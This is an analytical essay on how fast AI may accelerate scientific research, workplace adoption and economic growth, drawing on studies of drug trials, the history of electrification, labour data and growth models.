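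At least one drug discovered with AI has shown promise in patients. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In 2025, it published the results of a trial of 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and it was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Finding that out will take a larger and longer trial, however quickly AI found the molecule.

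Google DeepMind concludes that validation is the new bottleneck in science. AI has made ideas plentiful, but testing them is still slow and expensive. The gap between ideas and tests is growing in most fields, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. An AI agent that makes up a single fact deep in a long proposal can also waste months of laboratory work, and only an expert may be able to spot the error.

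If AI can identify which hypotheses are worth testing, it can still speed up science without any extra experiments. A laboratory that tests 50 hypotheses a year, of which 2% prove right, makes one discovery a year. If AI raises the success rate to 20%, the same laboratory makes ten. The most it could make is 50, but that would require AI to predict every result, and the experiments would then be largely unnecessary. Penadés's and Peltz's experiences suggest that AI can raise the success rate, but two successes that DeepMind selected aren't enough to estimate by how much.

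Amodei's case that AI will speed up biology also depends on choosing better ideas. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Such delays are the best argument that more intelligence would help even if experiments got no faster. But missed opportunities are easy to identify in hindsight, and nobody counts the equally plausible ideas that would have led nowhere.

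### Robots, simulations and parallel experiments

Robots can run experiments day and night, and many more at once than people can, but they can't make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. But DeepMind acknowledges that such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage.

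Running more experiments at once helps less than we might expect when each round depends on the last. Suppose a laboratory is searching a million related molecules, and each round of tests takes two weeks. If it can test ten groups at a time and keep the best one, each round cuts the number of candidates tenfold, and the search takes six rounds, or 12 weeks. With a hundred times as much equipment, each round cuts the number a thousandfold, and the search takes two rounds, or four weeks, which is only three times as fast. This is close to the harsher assumption in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote, where each doubling of effort brings the same small gain.

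Simulation could do more, because it replaces some rounds altogether. If a computer model could reliably rule out 99.9% of the molecules, even the smaller laboratory would need only three rounds. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years to produce what it did in one. But they add that it predicts only a protein's final shape, while experiments can also reveal other properties that matter for drugs. AlphaFold also learned from structures that people had measured over decades. Fields without such data would have to collect it first, and there is no comparable record of how drugs affect the whole human body.

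MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if experiments limit progress, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design each one and analyse its results. It could also find overlooked patterns in old data, and direct human workers until robots can take over. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell models that replace some animal tests. Both replies seem right that AI can ease these limits, but somebody first has to build the equipment and check that the new tests predict what happens in patients, and that check alone can take years.

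A century of progress in a decade therefore looks plausible for mathematics, where something like it may already have begun. Medicine would need a near-total change in how people test drugs. Doubling the pace of medical progress is much more realistic, because in the twelve-year example trials would only have to be 30% shorter. How much shorter experiments can get also affects which research should start early.

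### Could AI make science narrower or slower?

Some researchers worry that AI will draw scientists towards the same few topics. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. A likely reason is that AI works best on problems that already have plenty of data, so each scientist gains by moving to them even if science as a whole loses.

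The study can't fully separate AI's effect from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't, since ambitious people in popular fields may adopt it first. Most of the AI in those papers also predated today's agents and needed a large dataset for each task. An agent that can read the literature of any field might make neglected problems easier to work on. But 5% is an average over many years in which few scientists used AI, and the effect could grow as more of them do.

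AI's suggestions may be narrow too. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned to avoid errors can drift towards safe, familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. If every laboratory relied on the same two or three models, they would all share those models' blind spots. But the results of 2026 show that AI doesn't always follow the consensus. It refuted a hypothesis on which researchers had built a large body of theory, and it chose liver drugs that an expert had passed over.

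A flood of papers could also overwhelm reviewers. Scientists now use AI to write more papers and grant applications, and good writing no longer helps reviewers pick out good work. But AI can also help with reviewing. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt at the same problem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the attempt for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

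The most serious concern may be that people stop understanding the science. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Students who leave the work to agents may also never develop the judgement to supervise them. If people still choose the questions, science could slow down because nobody knows what to ask next. The risk is smaller when somebody explains a result, as happened within two days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or when AI can build on its own proofs without waiting for people to understand them.

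## How long do workplaces and institutions take to change?

Even if AI speeds up research, a discovery changes little until hospitals, factories and public bodies put it to use. Economists call this process diffusion, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long it will take.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, and Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

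A better model changes society through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The software examples below come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which also give a suitable measure for each stage.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Physicists work out electromagnetism | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Product development | Companies sell lamps and motors | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
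| Early adoption | A factory replaces its steam engine with a motor | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the whole factory | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics |

Faster AI research directly shortens only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. But evidence from workplaces could count against it.

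In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) test their view on software engineering, where AI is most capable and few laws restrict its use. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person will answer for. AI has taken over much of the building. But in a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold and the number of software releases by only 30%.

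An eightfold increase in coding speed is consistent with a 30% rise in output if coding was about 26% of the original work and nothing else changes. In studies cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. With a 26% share, even instant coding would raise output by only 36%.

The argument depends on the other steps staying at human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easy ones, and because teams will still have to understand what they deliver. That fits the GitHub data better than it fits Anthropic. If researchers there get about ten times as much done, as Cotra estimates, AI must already be helping with much of the deciding and checking. Anthropic may have adapted early, or it may just be unusual because its staff build the tool they use.

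Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they don't think this is close. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change.

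### Why factories took forty years to electrify

The usual precedent for how long workplaces take to change is the electric motor. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. According to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, which draws on the economic historian Paul David, only 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's 1990 paper, dates the 50% mark to about 1920. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the surge in US manufacturing productivity that followed. In the 1920s, total factor productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before.

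Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mostly because of their buildings. History News Network explains that in a steam-powered factory, a single huge engine drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine so that the belts could reach every machine. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the belts gained little.

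The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then spread the factory over one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this layout required a new building, and owners whose old buildings still worked had good reason to wait. Managers also had to learn to run the new kind of plant.

Some of these causes apply to AI, but others don't, since an office can use AI without new walls or wiring. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defends the parallel between electricity and computers against critics who thought the two had little in common. He argues that each needed many further inventions before it raised productivity. Nobody knows how much of the forty years was due to buildings and how much to learning, so we can't use the precedent to predict how long AI will take. It does show that replacing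 one part of an old process may achieve very little.

### Why AI could spread faster

AI reaches most workers through computers and software they already have. Survey data in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show that US adults have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

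Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that ChatGPT's early growth meant little, because it had gained 100 million users in two months but only another 100 million in the following year. The number of users has since grown about sixfold, which makes their argument much less convincing.

Their other objection, that a count of users doesn't show what people use AI for, holds up better. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, but use still varied widely in the 2026 safety report, from 18% in the US information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

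Electric motors supplied nearly 5% of factory power about twenty years after the first practical electric lamps. AI reached 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. AI's early adoption was therefore much faster, but the rest of its adoption matters more now.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. On this curve, the odds of use (the share of work that uses the technology divided by the share that doesn't) grow by a steady percentage each year. For motors, the odds grew by about 15% a year between 1899 and 1920.

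- At that rate, AI would reach half of all work tasks in about 2045.
- To meet the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast of 18% of working hours by 2030, the odds would have to grow by 29% a year (treating tasks and hours as roughly the same), and AI would reach half in about 2036.

Both dates refer to use of the technology, and reorganisation around it could come later. Manufacturing productivity began to surge only once electric motors supplied about half of factory power.

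Unlike a motor, AI might also help with its own rollout. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that highly capable systems could learn on the job and adapt to each organisation. TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026) lists data, identity, workflows and testing as the places where firms now get stuck. An agent could plausibly do much of the work needed in these areas, such as cleaning up old records or writing the code that connects two systems.

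The blogger theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that if companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings, no task seems permanently out of AI's reach, including managing other AIs. Human decision-making and checking would then stop being a bottleneck.

This argument is good where the barrier is the amount of work involved, but weaker where someone has to give permission. An agent could in minutes write a hospital's application to use a new device, but somebody else has to approve it. Staff may also refuse to hand over their work, or customers may insist on dealing with a person. New firms can avoid some of these problems by building around AI from the start, just as new factories could be designed around small motors. In industries that new firms can easily enter, change may therefore come mostly from old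 firms losing business.

### What agents can finish on their own

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do entire paid projects. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had completed, including architectural designs, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken 11.5 hours, and the average cost was $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if most of them think it is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

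In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. By November 2026, the best result had risen to 41.3%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing site, so its results don't show that AI can do two fifths of remote work. It leaves out physical work, teamwork, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Agents may also pass more often on cheap projects. In 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

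The index also mostly measures the middle of Narayanan and Kapoor's three steps, because somebody has already decided what to make and written a clear brief, and evaluators check the result. In 2025 the checking took them only 11 minutes on average, but they had a finished human version to compare with, which a real client wouldn't have.

Still, a client who can recognise good work could now try an AI first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. This could lower freelancers' prices and take away much of their work without any firm having to reorganise. A company's own employees are better protected, because their work includes more of what the index leaves out.

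### Jobs, layoffs and enrolment

US employment totals show little sign of AI so far. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions lowered the September and October totals by 78,000 jobs. But unemployment fell to 4%, and a loss of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from sampling error. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. The slowdown happened while AI was spreading, but these figures don't show that AI caused it.

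Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so spending on AI may have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI.

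Even 5,000 a month may be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI washing". When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble.

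New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. The true number is probably higher, since a company gains nothing by ticking the box. These figures are mostly evidence that employers' own explanations are a poor guide to AI's part in layoffs.

Hiring is a better place than layoffs to look for AI's effect on employment. Firing experienced staff means losing people who know how the business works, and a firm can shrink within a few years by not replacing those who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found employment of US software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study can't count people who became self-employed, so the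 true effect may be smaller. If the gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer software engineers than otherwise, possibly without any large layoffs.

AI has also destroyed some jobs by reducing demand for some companies' products. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead.

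Students seem to be reacting as well. According to National Student Clearinghouse data from October 2026, undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by 18% over two years, by about 7% in the first and more than 12% in the second. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects. Fear of AI is a likely reason, but a weak market for technology jobs would have the same effect, and students can't easily tell how much of that weakness AI caused. Graduate enrolment fell further, by 27% over two years, but graduate programmes rely heavily on students from abroad, so visa rules may explain part of that drop.

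Some of these changes come from what people expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Students who avoid computer science are also acting on expectations about AI. If they are wrong, there could be a shortage of software engineers around 2030, when this year's first-year students graduate.

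### Why institutions follow a different clock

A firm that ignores a useful technology can lose its customers to one that adopts it. Courts, regulators and licensing boards have no such rivals, so they usually change only when someone with authority changes the rules.

In medicine and law, many tasks legally require a licensed person, who can be sued or lose the licence if something goes wrong. AI can draft the prescription or the contract, but the professional still has to review it, which limits how much time AI can save. Kapoor and colleagues give bans on AI legal advice as an example of rules that hold back a useful technology, and also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Turnover within professions is also slow. If careers last forty years and people retire at a steady rate, only a quarter of a profession will have trained with a new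 technology after ten years.

Courts settle new questions, such as who is liable for an AI's mistake, only when a dispute reaches them, and appeals can add years. AI may even slow courts down. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that opposing lawyers could use it to outdo each other. If each side files ten times as many documents, the judge will have more to read and the case won't end any sooner.

*Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026) found that the difficulties university staff and students faced in adopting generative AI depended partly on their position in the institution, although each such factor explained only a modest part of the differences. A lecturer who wants students to use AI may first need the university to change how it sets exams, and it then takes years to see how graduates of the new course fare.

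Regulators are slow to change because they have to justify their decisions and their mistakes can kill people. Some also depend on equipment that is very hard to replace. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

These delays can be shortened, as the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines showed. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often stop thinking once they identify a bottleneck. They would respond to slow clinical trials for new drugs by asking what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the tests. Someone who expects AI to be very useful in medicine should therefore expect growing pressure to change the rules that now slow approval.

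### Signs that society has changed

Productivity statistics will take time to settle the argument. Firms often spend heavily on reorganising before they see any benefit, so productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Sarma and colleagues note that the lack of large economic effects so far fits both a J-curve and slow adoption. Stanford's AI100 study concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), which also fits both explanations.

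Other signs could appear sooner:

- **Output from firms.** Software releases per developer would rise nearly as fast as lines of code, which would mean that deciding and checking had sped up too.
- **Hiring.** Firms would hire fewer people for office jobs well beyond software while producing more. If output fell as well, a recession would be the likelier cause.
- **Legal responsibility.** A state would let an AI system prescribe a drug or represent a client without a licensed person's approval, and insurers would agree to cover its mistakes.
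- **Waiting times.** Court cases, building permits and drug trials would take much less time from start to finish.

Surveys already show more people using AI, and the slower growth in software jobs may be an early example of the second sign. The last two signs would be much stronger evidence of an AI transition, because they require institutions to give up checks they have relied on for decades.

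## Will economic growth accelerate within twenty years?

If firms and public bodies reorganise around AI, the economy should eventually grow faster, but forecasts of how much faster differ more than tenfold. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting with levels. We should first decide how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and only then work out the growth rate that would get them there. Rates that look small turn out to imply very large changes:

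| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 6.7 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 190 times | 2,600 times |

Growth would also have to rise gradually from about 2%, so it would need to be above the average in later years. If it stayed at 2% for the first seven years, income would have to grow about 7.2% a year over the next eight to double within fifteen.

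Even 4.7% a year is very high by past standards. US output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025). Korinek, Jones and colleagues note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that US GDP growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7% in 1999. Doubling income in fifteen years would therefore require sustaining that peak rate for the whole period.

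People in the AI industry often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's figure of 10–15% a year and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% or more. They also quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in the decade would require only about 15% a year.

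### How growth could explode

In the standard theory, labour limits growth. A firm that buys more machines without hiring anyone gets less from each new machine, because there are fewer people to run it. In a textbook economy where capital earns 40% of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 32%. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing for long.

If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output. Growth then depends on how much the economy invests, how much each machine produces and how fast machines wear out:

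growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy needs $3.50 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and 5% of its capital wears out each year.

- If it invests 25% of output, it grows by 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year.
- If it invests 50%, it grows by about 9% a year.
- If it invests 25% but each machine produces twice as much, it also grows by about 9%.

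So full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth, but it removes the force that would otherwise slow growth. If AI also keeps making machines more productive, the growth rate rises every year. In a review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek describe these effects as capital that can "self-replicate" and "self-improve", and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably have both.

The investment rate can affect growth as much as the technology does. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*).

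Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that AI workers could multiply much faster than people. More workers also produce more ideas, so doubling both machines and AI workers could more than double output. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

### How bottlenecks limit output

The usual objection is that machines won't do all the work, and that the tasks they can't do will hold back the rest. How much those tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one input with another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other.

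Take two equally important inputs, A and B, and measure each in units of today's amount. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Today A, B and output (Y) all equal 1. If AI doubles A while B stays at 1, output rises to 1.33. Ten times as much A raises it to 1.82, and unlimited A raises it to only 2. If the people who used to produce A all move to B and double it, output can at most quadruple. The formula for output has the same form as the one for a drug programme held up by its trials.

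The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. With two equally important inputs, one of them unlimited and the other fixed, it is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times today's |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 2.9 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists on opposite sides of the debate use different rows. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19%. That matches the row for 0.2. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a default value equivalent to about 0.61. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. These estimates all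 come from economies in which machines did little cognitive work, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines do most of it.

Bottlenecks are, however, a better argument against lasting explosive growth than against a few years of extraordinary growth, because output can rise quickly until it reaches the limit they set. Doubling output takes growth of 2.3% a year over thirty years, or 15% a year over five. With Epoch AI's elasticity, making 30% of inputs unlimited would raise output by at most 73% if nothing else changed, which is 20% a year if spread over three years. In Epoch AI's full simulation, growth also passes 20% when AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated 50–70%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly concludes that partial automation could cause a short surge despite substantial bottlenecks, if the automation happens within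 about ten years.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of automation to argue that the change will be slow. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster rate. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, automating another 10% of the economy would add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Explosive growth would require machines to improve much faster than in the past, take over tasks much faster, or both.

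The results of their model vary widely with these assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year. In the model's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and extends a century-old trend in which some tasks, though fewer over time, are always left for people. A sufficiently general AI could do those tasks too, and firms might find ways to produce things without the slowest steps. This is a fair criticism of extending the trend, but it assumes AI that can also do physical work and get people's permission to do it.

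### One formula, two answers

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years. Their answers differed tenfold. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs, which the formula simply multiplies together:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
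|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

The gap comes from several inputs. Aghion and Bunel's first figure is three times Acemoglu's, their second is 2.2 times and their third is 1.5 times. Together with a small difference in labour's share, these multiply to a factor of about ten. But even the higher estimate adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

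Acemoglu's inputs imply that firms will profitably automate tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within a decade. By the end of 2025, workers were already using AI for 5.7% of their tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because plenty of AI use saves little or no money, but Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low.

The formula also misses new products and any speed-up in research, because it only adds up savings on work that people already do. It is an approximation that works best for small changes. It measures productivity rather than GDP, which can rise much more if cheap AI leads firms to invest heavily in machines.

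### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model that includes investment and unemployment. They divide work into cognitive jobs, which employ 62% of US workers, and all others, which AI doesn't directly affect. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones, often in unfamiliar occupations. The three scenarios, published in September 2026, describe the start of 2030:

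| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
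| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. But they asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI, and when the researchers fed the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

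In the extreme scenario, the economy becomes a third larger, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI. Pay in other jobs is nearly 34% higher, because demand for work that AI can't do rises as the economy gets richer.

This scenario reaches 15% growth without robots and with an elasticity of only 0.5. Nearly all the growth comes from doing existing work more cheaply and from extra investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger. AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6%, partly because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The scenario is therefore a good example of growth surging despite bottlenecks. But the model stops at 2030, so it can't show how long the surge would last.

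The extreme scenario assumes a doubtful speed of adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, so its share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years. Their estimate is cautious, because it gives only half weight to uses in which AI assists a person and none to tasks for which people seldom use it. Even so, firms would have to change far faster than they did with electric motors or have so far with AI.

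Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that we will learn over the next year or two how fast capabilities improve and spread. GDP will be less informative during that time, because the scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027 and an unrelated recession or boom could hide the early signs.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect something between the modest and substantial scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of about 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2% or less that official forecasters usually predict.

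The economists also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as a person. Robots can help in any home or factory, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that this scenario would describe 2030 better than a slow or moderate one. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario was only 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed half the fall to AI.

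According to the Forecasting Research Institute, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the gain is 32% by 2030, from AI that can do far less than the AI the Institute considers, so the two groups can't both be right about how very capable AI would affect growth.

The economists reasoned that adoption would be slow, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others mentioned war, social collapse or human extinction, which would help explain the low end of the interval.

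Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about when it will arrive. News of faster AI progress should therefore change economists' forecasts only a little. If the average economist raised their estimated probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, their growth forecast would rise by about 0.4 percentage points.

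Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that people start from different beliefs about how the world usually changes. Both sides can cite history. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing an earlier report on explosive growth, observed that past accelerations added about three percentage points to growth, never thirty. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu replies that growth is far faster now than before the Industrial Revolution, so a large proportional jump would not be new. Besiroglu adds that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Those countries could copy existing technology, but their growth shows that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed.

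People have also had good reasons to expect faster growth before, and been wrong. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economist in the late 1960s could have cited rising education, cheap computing and computers that helped design better computers. US growth slumped after 1970 instead.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas expect AI to become extremely capable, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their more reasonable baseline is 4–5%. They argue that double-digit growth would require five things, all at once:

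1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large share of their money on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

If these five were independent, each would need a probability of about 72% for all of them to have a 20% chance of happening together. But they are linked, because AI that automates research well would probably also automate other work sooner. Multiplying the probabilities therefore makes the combination look less likely than it is.

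It also isn't clear that all five are necessary. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with AI doing only 30% of all work and hardly any boost from new ideas. Moll and Imas could reply that the scenario assumes very rapid progress in AI, and that growth would soon slow without robots and new discoveries. Their list is much more convincing for growth that lasts a decade or more.

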